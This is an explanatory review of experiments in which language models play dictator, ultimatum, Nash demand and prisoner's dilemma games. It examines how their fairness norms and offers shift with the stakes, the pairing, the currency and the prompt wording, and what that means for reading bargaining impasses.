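# How framing and stakes shift language models' fairness norms, and what this means for measuring bargaining impasses

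## What does it mean for two language models to disagree about a fair split?

In bargaining, two or more parties settle how to share a gain that none of them can get alone. Economists have long studied it with small games played for money, and researchers now run the same games on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do so partly because companies have begun to let these models act as agents on people's behalf instead of only answering questions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites Perplexity's shopping assistant, which makes purchases, and describes emerging markets in which AI agents negotiate on both sides.

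Two language models bargaining over a split will sometimes fail to agree. They may have different ideas of what is fair, or they may have no settled idea, so that one of them would have asked for less if the prompt had named a different sum or used different words.

### Three games about dividing money

In the **dictator game**, one player decides alone how to divide a sum of money. A dictator with $100 who gives away $30 keeps $70. Because the recipient can't refuse the split, the gift is a fairly direct measure of how much the dictator is willing to give up.

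The **ultimatum game** adds a veto. A proposer offers $30 of the $100. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets $70 and the responder gets $30. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The offer now reflects both generosity and fear of rejection. That fear is reasonable among people. In the experiments reviewed in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), offers often average 40 to 50% of the money, and responders often reject offers below 20%. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues ran the game with and without the veto, using real payment, and got significantly different outcomes. They concluded that fairness alone cannot explain proposers' offers. It doesn't seem to fully explain language models' offers either. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that some models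 make strikingly generous ultimatum offers, and that the reasoning behind those offers is about the risk of rejection.

In the **Nash demand game**, two players each claim part of a sum, say $100, without seeing the other's claim. Claims of $55 and $40 are compatible, so each player gets what they claimed and the remaining $5 goes to nobody. If the claims add up to more than $100, both players get nothing (or, in some versions, whatever they held before the game). A player's claim depends on what they think is fair, what they would like, and what they guess the other player will claim.

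Affonso tested 25 language models on 38 games, including the Nash demand game. In that game, Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41% of the total. Two players who each demand 41% will always agree, but they will leave 18% of the money unclaimed. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. When different models played each other in the demand game, they demanded between 32 and 51% of the total however cooperative they were, so a model's cooperation rate is little help in predicting how it splits money.

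### Norms, demands and impasses

A *fairness norm* is a rule, stated or inferred from choices, that specifies which division of a good is fair in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes accounts on which a social norm also requires people who prefer to conform if others do, and who expect that others will. A model can follow the rule "split it equally" without expecting others to follow it.

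A *demand* is the share of the total that an agent claims for itself. An *impasse* is a bargain that ends without agreement even though some agreement would have left both sides better off. Suppose one agent claims $60 of $100 and the other claims $50. The claims exceed the money by $10, so both agents get nothing, though a split of $55 and $45 (or almost any other) would have been better for both. The impasse shows that the demands were too high together, but not whether the $60 claim came from a view about fairness, an attempt to get more, or a quirk of the prompt.

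### Normative disagreement

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give a precise account of how two artificial agents can clash over fairness. They consider two parties, such as companies, that each train a system independently and then let the systems interact. The systems face a *bargaining problem* if the game has several stable outcomes that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change would help one side without hurting the other, and the two parties rank those outcomes differently, so that both want an agreement but prefer different ones.

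To choose among the possible agreements an agent needs some rule, and Stastny and colleagues write such rules as *welfare functions*, formulas that give each outcome a single score from the payoffs V₁ and V₂ of the two players. If a breakdown is worth zero to both, three of the standard ones are:

- utilitarian: V₁ + V₂, the total
- egalitarian: min(V₁, V₂), the payoff of the worse-off player
- Nash: V₁ × V₂, the product

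All three welfare functions are impartial, in that swapping the players' names leaves the score unchanged. *Normative disagreement* occurs when agents differ over the principle for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. In this formal version, it means that the agents were trained using inconsistent welfare functions.

Whether the difference matters depends on the game. A game is symmetric if, whenever the players can reach payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). In the usual example, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Bach gives them payoffs of 3 and 2, Stravinsky gives 2 and 3, and going separately gives nothing. Tossing a coin that both can see gives each of them 2.5 on average. This is optimal under every impartial welfare function, so two agents with different principles would still agree on it.

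Stastny and colleagues then change the payoffs so that Bach gives 4 and 1 while Stravinsky gives 2 and 2. The scores come apart:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin toss (expected) | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

A utilitarian agent chooses Bach, an egalitarian agent chooses Stravinsky, and an agent that maximises the Nash product chooses the coin flip. All three choices are reasonable, which is why agents can disagree in asymmetric problems. Some demands in these problems are still unreasonable. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), a player who held out for the second couldn't justify it with any impartial welfare function.

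Stastny and colleagues ran their experiments on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, not on language models. They compared *self-play*, where an agent meets the partner it trained with, with *cross-play*, where it meets an agent from a separate training run. For a language model, the equivalents are playing a copy of itself and playing a different model. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, cross-play mostly went well. In asymmetric bargaining problems, cross-play went somewhat worse between agents with the same welfare function and much worse between agents with different ones.

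In one of their results, two agents with different fairness principles failed to cooperate in one seating but not in the other. The agents played a grid game about collecting coins, scored from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best result under some welfare function. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, and two inequity-averse agents (who accept a lower total in exchange for a more even split) scored 0.95. With a utilitarian in the first seat and an inequity-averse agent in the second, the score fell to 0.12, but with the seats swapped it was 0.92.

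The paper proposes *norm-adaptive* policies as a remedy, which can follow different norms depending on how the interaction has gone. The paper's version starts with one welfare function and checks whether a partner who departs from it is following another acceptable one. If so, it redraws its own choice from its list of acceptable functions, and it punishes only behaviour that fits nothing on the list. In the bad seating, making one of the two agents adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But a flexible agent can be exploited, because if it accepts either principle and its partner accepts only one, it ends up with the partner's.

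### An equal split against a proportional one

The same structure appears with plain money when the parties have contributed different amounts. For example, suppose two agents share $100 from a joint project, where A's work brought in $25 and B's brought in $75. Each agent holds one of two norms, an equal split or a split in proportion to contribution, and claims the amount it would get under that norm.

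| A's norm | B's norm | A claims | B claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Proportional | Proportional | $25 | $75 | $100 |
| Equal | Proportional | $50 | $75 | $125 |
| Proportional | Equal | $25 | $50 | $75 |

In the third row, the agents' claims exceed the money available by $25, so a demand game ends in an impasse. In the fourth row, the agents disagree just as much about what is fair, but each holds the norm that favours the other, so they reach a deal and leave $25 unclaimed. Counting impasses would miss the disagreement in the fourth row.

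The figures come from Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, who also asked how much the parties must care about fairness before a clash becomes fatal. In their model a bargainer who gets the share x and thinks s is fair has utility x − β(x − s)², where β is the weight on fairness, and a breakdown is worth zero. The smallest share that the bargainer will accept is then

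(1 + 2βs − √(1 + 4βs)) / 2β.

Two earlier studies put the average weight among people at 6.0 and 7.7. With β = 8, A (who thinks half is fair) would accept as little as about $30, and B (who thinks three quarters is fair) as little as $50. Any split that gives A between $30 and $50 is better for both than a breakdown. By the same formula, β has to reach about 32 before no acceptable split is left. If the two sides instead think their fair shares are four fifths and three quarters, no acceptable split is left even at β = 8. Incompatible norms therefore produce an immediate impasse in a one-shot demand game where each side claims its full fair share, but may only produce haggling in a longer negotiation.

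Experiments with people broadly fit this. In Birkeland and Tungodden's experiment, pairs bargained over money they had produced together. All 15 pairs with identical production and pay rates split the money equally, and only one needed more than five rounds. Of the 97 pairs who differed in production or pay rate, 51% settled on an unequal split, and 22 needed more than five rounds. Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, likewise found that a sense of entitlement affects opening offers, concessions and breakdowns.

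Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to the table above. Two players could claim shares of £10 if they pooled four aces, and the experimenters varied how many aces each player held. With two aces each, 95% of players demanded £5. When the aces were split one to three, 48% of those with a single ace still demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50, while among those with three aces 52% demanded £5, 24% demanded £6 and 12% demanded £7.50. These demands can match a norm of equality or proportionality without being motivated by it. The cards were random, so nobody had earned anything, and a player may have picked £5 because it seemed like the number the other player would expect, which economists call a focal point.

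### What a failed bargain leaves open

Stastny and colleagues knew each agent's principle in their experiments because they had written it into the training. Nobody writes one into the training of a general-purpose language model, so an evaluator has to infer the norm from behaviour, and often the evidence is a list of failed bargains. For example, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports 1,080 bargains between language model agents, of which 330 ended without agreement. Breakdowns were generally less common when the agents had fairness-oriented objectives than when both had aggressive ones, and certain patterns of talk were associated with failure, but the study does not identify the cause.

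The claims of $60 and $50 could have different explanations. The first model may hold a norm under which it deserves more, and would claim $60 however the problem was framed. Or both models may favour equal splits, but the first raises its claim to $60 when the prompt names a larger total, uses a different currency or casts it as a seller. The record of the bargain would be the same in both cases. Only the first would be a disagreement about principles, and even then some variation in a model's claims is legitimate, because a sensible norm may treat different situations differently.

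People also abandon division rules they have chosen. In *When Norms are Abandoned*, Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) had students choose a rule before they knew whether they would be the larger or the smaller contributor. Pairs who had chosen the same rule could later apply it or bargain instead, and 48% of them ended up bargaining. Among the pairs that bargained, the larger contributor reopened the matter in all 20 that had chosen equal division, and the smaller contributor did so in 42 of the 43 that had chosen proportional division. These pairs had agreed on a principle in advance, so a breakdown in their bargaining would be poor evidence that they held different principles.

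To find out whether agents' appeals to fairness are perfunctory, an analyst has to compare what the agents said with what they finally did. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, has a label for messages that use fairness to justify a plan, such as a proposal to take five units each because an even split is fair, but the label applies whether or not the appeal is sincere.

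Dividing $100 with no history is a weak test of whether two models share a fairness norm, because the problem is symmetric and doesn't separate the main norms. The egalitarian and Nash rules both pick $50 each, the utilitarian total is $100 however the money is divided, and proportionality can't be applied without a record of contributions. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most language models favour equal splits in dictator-style games. This is consistent with the models sharing a norm, but also with their holding several norms that would conflict once one side had contributed more. The test can still show whether a model's claim shifts when only the size or description of the sum changes. No impartial principle requires $60 over $50 here, so a clash between such principles would not explain a shift.

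## Do models' preferred splits change with the amount at stake?

A model that always splits money equally should offer half of $10 and half of $10,000. A purely selfish proposer in the ultimatum game should also ignore the size of the sum, because a responder who cares only about money will accept the smallest possible offer. Under either rule, the offered share should not change with the *stake*, the total amount that the prompt puts up for division.

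The amount at stake might still matter because rejecting the same percentage is more expensive when the sum is larger. Turning down 10% of $10 costs a responder $1, but turning down 10% of $10,000 costs $1,000. A proposer might therefore expect fewer rejections when the sum is large, and offer a smaller share. This reasoning doesn't apply to the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer.

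Most models that researchers have tested at several stakes change their offers, but not all in the same direction. Many models' offers go up and down from one amount to the next.

### Six models dividing $10 to $10,000

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to propose splits of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 in the ultimatum game. The model played for itself or advised a human, and the other player was an AI or a person, which makes four pairings. They aimed for 50 answers for each combination of model, amount and pairing, though some combinations have more. They started a fresh conversation for each answer and threw out answers whose shares didn't add up to the total. All the models except GPT-5 mini were open models run on a consumer laptop, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

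In a second set of prompts, the models answered as the responder and named the smallest share they would accept. The table gives both results as percentages of the total, and changes in percentage points per tenfold increase in the stake.

| Model | Mean offer | Change in offer | Mean minimum share | Change in minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | 33.1 | −5.1 | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2 | +5.7 | 11.8 | −5.8 |
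| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +0.3* | 0.2 | 0.0* |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9 | −13.2 | 36.3 | −4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1 | −9.3 | 10.0 | +2.7 |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3 | −5.5 | 46.7 | +0.4* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A negative number in the third column means that the model offers a smaller share and claims a larger one for itself as the sum grows. Four models do this. The effect is large for the smaller Llama, whose fitted offer falls from 83% of $10 to 44% of $10,000. Gemma offers a larger share as the sum grows, and its fitted offer starts below DeepSeek's and ends above it. GPT-5 mini offers very little at every stake, close to what the textbook selfish player would offer.

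The amount alone explains little of the variation in offers: 37% for the smaller Llama and less than 10% for the others. That might suggest that the models answer more or less at random, but most of them don't. Within a given combination of amount and pairing, the answers are quite consistent. When Araujo and Uhlig let the effect of the stake differ between pairings, their regression explained 84 to 94% of the variation in four of the six models. (The exceptions are GPT-5 mini at 29% and Mistral at 14%.)

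Adding up the coefficients of that regression gives the effect of a tenfold increase in each pairing, again in percentage points:

| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a human | Advising a human, against an AI | Advising a human, against a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | −16 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Gemma 3 | −15 | +6 | +29 | +3 |
| GPT-5 mini | −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Llama 3.2 | −12 | +1 | −50 | −15 |
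| Llama 3.3 | +5 | −27 | −3 | +11 |
| Mistral | −3 | −7 | −5 | −5 |

DeepSeek's average change of −5.1 points comes almost entirely from one pairing. When it plays for itself against another AI, its fitted offer falls from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. In the other three pairings the stake makes next to no difference. Gemma's average of +5.7 combines a fall of 15 points per step in one pairing with a rise of 29 in another, so it describes neither. The larger Llama also changes direction from pairing to pairing. Only Mistral responds in roughly the same way throughout. (These are straight-line fits, and some of them can't hold over the whole range. The smaller Llama's −50 starts from an offer of 100%, so the line would reach zero at $1,000.)

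The pairing also has large effects. At $10, the larger Llama offered about 92% when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a human. DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than it offered other AIs, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. Each pairing's prompt was worded differently, with "You have $10 to distribute" in one and "I need your help with an economic problem" in another, so the differences could come from the phrasing as well as from the identity of the players.

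### Offers that the same model would refuse

Comparing the offers with the minimum shares gives a rough idea of how often such models would fail to agree. GPT-5 mini's average offer of 7.5% is below the average minimum of all five other models, but well above its own minimum of 0.2%. Based on these averages, it would probably reach agreement in self-play but often fail to in cross-play.

DeepSeek suggested lower offers than it would accept itself. When it advised a human who was making an offer to an AI, it suggested about 10% at every stake. When it was the AI receiving an offer from a human, its minimum was about 27% of $10 and 13% of $10,000. Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much of the obtainable payoff each proposer would lose if the AI responder had the same model's minimum. For DeepSeek in this pairing, the loss was 100% because every offer would be rejected. Since both sides would be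 copies of one model, the impasse is more likely to come from the model changing its idea of an acceptable share with the role it is assigned than from a difference in principles.

The minimum shares that models accept also change with the stakes, but these changes don't track the changes in their offers. As the sum grows, Gemma offers more but accepts a lower minimum share. The larger Llama offers less but requires a higher minimum share, and that increase too comes from a single pairing. Its minimum rises by 17 points for each tenfold increase in the sum when it responds for itself to another AI, and falls by about 3 points in every other pairing.

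### Ten models and a human benchmark

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment with ten language models in place of people. In the original experiment, reported in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011), 916 people in villages in Northeast India played for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees of real money. The largest sum was about $410 at the time, or roughly 1,600 hours of local wages. As the argument about costly rejection predicts, responders became less likely to reject low offers as the stakes rose, and average offers fell from 24% of the smallest sum to 12% of the largest.

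Two details of the original experiment matter for the comparison. First, Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how responders reacted to low offers, so the instructions explained that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero and that a proposer should therefore offer the minimum. Offers were low throughout as a result. Second, only 24 proposers played for the largest sum. According to a later meta-analysis that Polachek and colleagues cite, the sample is too small to settle how people in general respond to stakes.

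Polachek and colleagues kept these instructions and added a fifth stake of 200,000 rupees. They told the model that it owned either nothing or 493 rupees beforehand, which was the average that some of the original players had earned in an earlier task. They also ran a dictator version, and asked each model 150 times in every condition. The average ultimatum offers, in percent of the total, were:

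| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
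| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

(The names are those in the paper's results. Its appendix lists the identifiers of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 for the models it calls Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1.)

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share each time the stake rose, and part of that fall comes from making offers in whole rupees. The smallest offer, one rupee, is 5% of 20 rupees but 0.5% of 200, so a model that nearly always offers the minimum will seem to become less generous as the stake rises. Kimi K1.5 offered exactly one rupee out of 20 every time and about one out of 200, but then offered 19% of 2,000 and almost nothing at higher stakes.

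An analysis that fits a single trend can miss irregular patterns like Kimi's. GPT-3.5 Turbo's offers rise from under 9% to 39% and then fall to 10%, yet its estimated coefficient on the logarithm of the stake is 0.000. A reader who saw only the coefficient would conclude that the stake has no effect on the model's offers.

The other changes to the prompt had effects of similar size. Telling the models about the 493 rupees lowered offers from nine of the ten, by 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi and by 1 to 9 points for the other seven. The same information had no clear effect on people. The basic prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and Polachek and colleagues also tested a version that repeated this near the end. The repetition raised Kimi's offers by 30 points, Opus's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, and lowered Sonnet's by 7.

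The repeated sentence also changed how some models responded to the stake. Opus's offers fell by about 4 points per tenfold increase in the stake without the sentence, but by only about half a point with it. With the sentence, Sonnet offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers, whatever the stake or the wealth. A single redundant sentence removed most or all of these two models' sensitivity to stakes, which suggests that this sensitivity isn't a fixed trait either.

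### The dictator game moves too

In Polachek and colleagues' dictator games, the share that models gave changed with the stake even though the recipient could not reject it. This suggests that models don't offer less at high stakes only because they expect fewer rejections. GPT-5.1 gave away 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. Its offers in the ultimatum game stayed between 42 and 50%, so removing the veto made it more sensitive to the stake. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly a fifth of 2,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 34% at the lowest stake and 13% at 20,000 rupees.

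Not every model's split changed with the stake. GPT-4 gave between 48 and 50% at every stake, and DeepSeek-R1 always gave practically nothing. An evaluator who had tested only these two could reasonably have reported that the amount at stake doesn't affect what share dictators give.

Half of the ten models gave away more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer. This is the reverse of what a strategic player would do. Polachek and colleagues interpret it as a failure to distinguish the two games. A simpler explanation in some cases may be that the ultimatum instructions contain a longer argument for the minimum offer, which might lead a model that follows the text closely to offer less.

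### Rescaling a prisoner's dilemma

The ultimatum game isn't ideal for testing whether the amount *should* matter, because of the argument about costly rejection. An invariance test is cleaner, because it changes only something that in theory should make no difference and checks whether behaviour stays the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran one on the prisoner's dilemma in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Their test measures cooperation, not how money is divided, so its figures can't be read as demands.

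The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and states the outcomes as penalties to minimise. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets 10. Han and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard utility theory, multiplying every payoff by a positive number leaves the ranking of outcomes, the best replies and the equilibria unchanged. A player who cares only about the stated penalties should therefore cooperate equally often at every scale.

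Five models each played copies of themselves for ten rounds per game, in five languages, with one-line instructions to be cooperative or selfish. That came to 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. These are the lowest and highest cooperation rates that each model reached across the ten scales:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
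| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

All five differences are larger than chance would produce, but they don't all go in the same direction. In English, Grok's cooperation rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest, while Gemini's fell from 94% to 60%. Six of the ten pairs of models had negatively correlated response curves. Averaging the five models therefore cancels much of the effect, so the pooled curve moves by only 15 points, although the average model moves by 25.

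Han and colleagues then split the variance between conditions into its sources. Which model was playing accounted for 45%. The payoff scale accounted for 6% through a shift common to all models (a frame main effect) and another 18% through effects that differed between models (a model-by-frame interaction). The common effect depends heavily on Grok. Without Grok, its share falls to 0.9% and is no longer statistically significant, even though each of the other four models still responds to the scale.

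Language had almost no effect common to all models (1.5%) but a large effect that varied by model (17%). The second figure should be read with caution because the templates have a flaw, which Han and colleagues kept from an earlier study to keep the results comparable. The Chinese and Arabic versions list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward, so a model that took the numbers as rewards would be playing a different game. Comparisons across scales within one language still show that the numbers matter, but a difference between, say, Chinese and French may have nothing to do with the language.

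The scale also changed how the models responded to instructions to be cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty is above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative, GPT cooperated about equally under both instructions, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told to be selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Grok may have understood cooperation as cooperating with the interrogator.

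It isn't clear how much of this carries over to bargaining. Affonso found that models' cooperation rates are poor predictors of what they demand in the Nash demand game, so Grok's 64-point swing is no reason to expect a similar swing in its offers. The method would be easy to apply to bargaining, though. For the same reason, multiplying every amount in a demand game by ten should not change the share players demand, provided that they care only about the amounts and value each extra unit equally.

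### A study that found no effect of pot size

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), however, report in *What Do LLMs Want?* that the size of the pot does not meaningfully affect offers in the dictator game. They treat this as a sign that the models' preferences are consistent, but the same models changed their offers a great deal when Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a different kind of transaction. Differences in the statistics, the game or the models could explain why the pot-size result differs from the others.

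The statistics are a large part of the answer. Cook and colleagues fitted a regression in which the offer depends on the pot size in dollars, so its coefficient is the change in the offered share for each extra dollar. The tables round to three decimals, and the coefficient appears as 0.000. Suppose the true value were −0.0004. It would still print as −0.000, but between pots of $10 and $1,000 the offer would fall by

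990 × 0.0004 = 0.396,

or about 40 percentage points. The example prompts include pots of $510 and $1,000,000. Over a range of a million dollars, a model that went from giving nothing to giving everything would have a coefficient of 0.000001. Some of the printed zeros are also statistically significant, including those for OLMo 2 and Llama 4 Scout, which means that the regression did detect some effect there. Its size has been lost in the rounding.

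One of the tables covers a disguised version of the game, with 39 answers per model, and uses the logarithm of the pot, which would capture a change per tenfold increase. One of the five models always offered zero. None of the other four shows a clear effect, but the estimates are imprecise. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the coefficient is −0.025 with a standard error of 0.026. Even if the logarithm is to base 10, which gives the smallest effect, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 8 points per tenfold increase to a rise of about 3. DeepSeek's average fall of 5 points in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment is well within this interval.

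Cook and colleagues also have stronger evidence. They ran further regressions on about 4,700 answers per model, collected while the models played invented characters, and found that the size of the pot had no significant effect on any of the eight models. In the basic game, the prompt's point of view and the other controls explain 85 to 89% of the variation for two of the Mistral models, which leaves little for the pot to explain. Both results make a strong linear trend unlikely for these models, but neither rules out the kind of up-and-down response that gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a slope of zero.

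The choice of game can't be the whole explanation, since several of Polachek and colleagues' models responded strongly to the stake as dictators. It probably does matter for Gemma 3, the only model tested at the same size in both Cook's and Araujo and Uhlig's experiments. As a dictator in Cook's basic game, Gemma always offered zero, which can't go any lower, but it changed its offers a lot with the stake when the other player could veto them.

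The experiments also differed in the form of the answer. Cook and colleagues asked for a proportion between 0 and 1, whereas the other two experiments asked proposers for an amount of money. A given split is the same proportion at any stake, so a model could state it without taking the sum into account. This may not explain the difference in results, though, because Araujo and Uhlig also asked responders for a proportion, and the minimum shares of four of the six models still changed with the amount.

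The remaining explanation is that the models really do differ, as the dictator results of GPT-4 and Sonnet 4.5 already suggest. At most, the study supports the claim that the models it tested show no strong trend with pot size in the dictator game. It is much weaker evidence that language models in general have a norm that doesn't depend on the stake.

### Why would the amount matter?

One possible explanation for the generous offers is fear of rejection, which Araujo and Uhlig propose in the later version of their paper. Mistral, for example, advised a human to keep $1 and give an AI $9, on the grounds that this would maximise the chance of getting anything at all. The models mostly used even the word "fairness" as a way to get the offer accepted, and many kept using it as their offers moved away from an equal split. In the first version, Araujo and Uhlig also suggested that offers above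 half come from training that rewards models for being helpful and polite.

Fear of rejection could explain why an offer is high. To explain why the offer changes with the stake, the model would also have to believe that responders become more or less demanding as the sum grows. This can't explain changes in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject an offer. In the ultimatum game, a model's offers fit poorly with its own behaviour as a responder. When Gemma advised a human facing an AI, its fitted offer rose from about zero at $10 to 86% at $10,000. When Gemma took the AI's place as responder, the minimum it would accept fell from about 12% to 4%. Gemma may expect other AIs to be more demanding than itself. The stated reasons may also have little to do with how the model arrived at the number, and Araujo and Uhlig warn against relying on them.

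A second possibility is that the models don't handle the numbers as magnitudes. A model reads a number as one or more tokens, the pieces of text it processes, and 2,000 and 20,000 may bring up quite different associations from its training text. This would fit the irregular results. As a dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave half of 200 rupees, a fifth of 2,000 and half of 200,000, and it's hard to think of a view about money that would justify that pattern. Grok's cooperation dipped similarly, from 88% at a scale of 10 to 65% at 100, then rose to 87% at 1,000.

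Han and colleagues tested a narrow version of this idea on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the penalties tenfold in the same format changed it by about 10 points. So an extra zero after the decimal point doesn't explain the effect in that model. Writing the amounts in words or in scientific notation would be a stronger test. They also point out that the story and the instructions stay the same when the payoffs grow, so larger numbers might influence the model more relative to the surrounding text.

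Conflicting instructions may add to the instability. In one reasoning trace that Polachek and colleagues print, DeepSeek-R1 has 20 rupees to divide. The trace cites people's tendency to reject offers below 20%, the instructions' push towards offering 1 rupee, and the requirement to answer as a human, then goes back and forth between 1, 5, 8 and 10. If two considerations are that evenly balanced, a small change anywhere in the prompt could change the answer.

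Finally, Polachek and colleagues promise payment in cash and in private in their prompt, but the model can't receive or spend money. Higher stakes are supposed to make people more careful because a rejected offer costs them more, but raising the amount in the prompt doesn't raise that cost for a language model. These experiments measure something closer to how a person answers a question about an imaginary sum.

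Imaginary sums are a poor guide to fairness in people too. Forsythe and colleagues ran the dictator and ultimatum games with and without real payment. When they repeated the experiments, the paid results held up for both games, but the unpaid results for the ultimatum game did not. Doubling the sum in the paid games made no difference. Han and colleagues summarise other experiments with real money, which find that people offer a slightly smaller share as stakes grow. The direction of this effect is usually the same across studies, and it appears mainly when the sums are large compared with people's income.

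The models' responses to stakes look different from people's. They are often larger, they conflict in direction, and in the prisoner's dilemma much of the change happens among payoffs so small that no person would care about the difference. So the models are probably not just reproducing a human reaction to high stakes that they learned from text, although they might be reproducing a distorted version of it.

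The effect can still cause harm when the model has no money of its own at risk, because a user it bargains for does. The amounts will also vary from one deal to the next. If the agent's demand changes with the amount in the prompt, a test at $100 may be a poor guide to what it will claim at $10,000.

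## Do they change with the currency, the wording or the order of the prompt?

A larger sum changes the deal, but writing "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", or listing one option before another, changes nothing relevant to fairness. If a model's split shifts with these details, the shift doesn't reflect a fairness principle.

Some models keep to an even split through nearly every change in currency, wording or order, at least when the problem is as simple as dividing $10. Others shift a lot, and the shifts can be even larger when the problem has no obvious answer.

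### Ten wordings of one dictator game

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game by hand and ran each one ten times, which gave up to 100 answers per model in each condition. Their starting point was a sum of $10 and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." (A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's first message.) They then changed one feature at a time, with eight variants of each:

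- the system prompt: an empty one, three very short ones, and four long ones from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots
- the amount, including small and large whole numbers and numbers with 10 or 20 decimal places
- the unit, including several currencies, different ways of writing the same currency, litres of water and kilograms of rice

The eight models are old now, and most were cheap versions even at the time, such as Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Most of the eight tended to split the sum in half whatever the condition, whereas people keep more than two thirds on average, according to a meta-analysis that Einwiller and colleagues cite. When the models departed from an even split, they usually gave away more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen was more inclined than the others to keep it.

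DeepSeek and Claude barely moved from 50/50. Gemini and Grok were erratic, and Mixtral was somewhat erratic too. Gemini's share changed sharply with small rewordings of the instructions, and it gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Einwiller and colleagues show these results as plots, without exact figures.

The Bitcoin comparison is the cleanest of the unit tests because its two labels mean the same thing. Switching from dollars to bitcoins, however, also made the sum far more valuable because the number stayed at 10, so any effect could come from the higher stake. Using water or rice may also change the moral problem. People need water to live, and the tenth litre matters less than the first, so it could be sensible to divide water differently from money. Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that changing the amount or the unit doesn't leave the task exactly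 equivalent.

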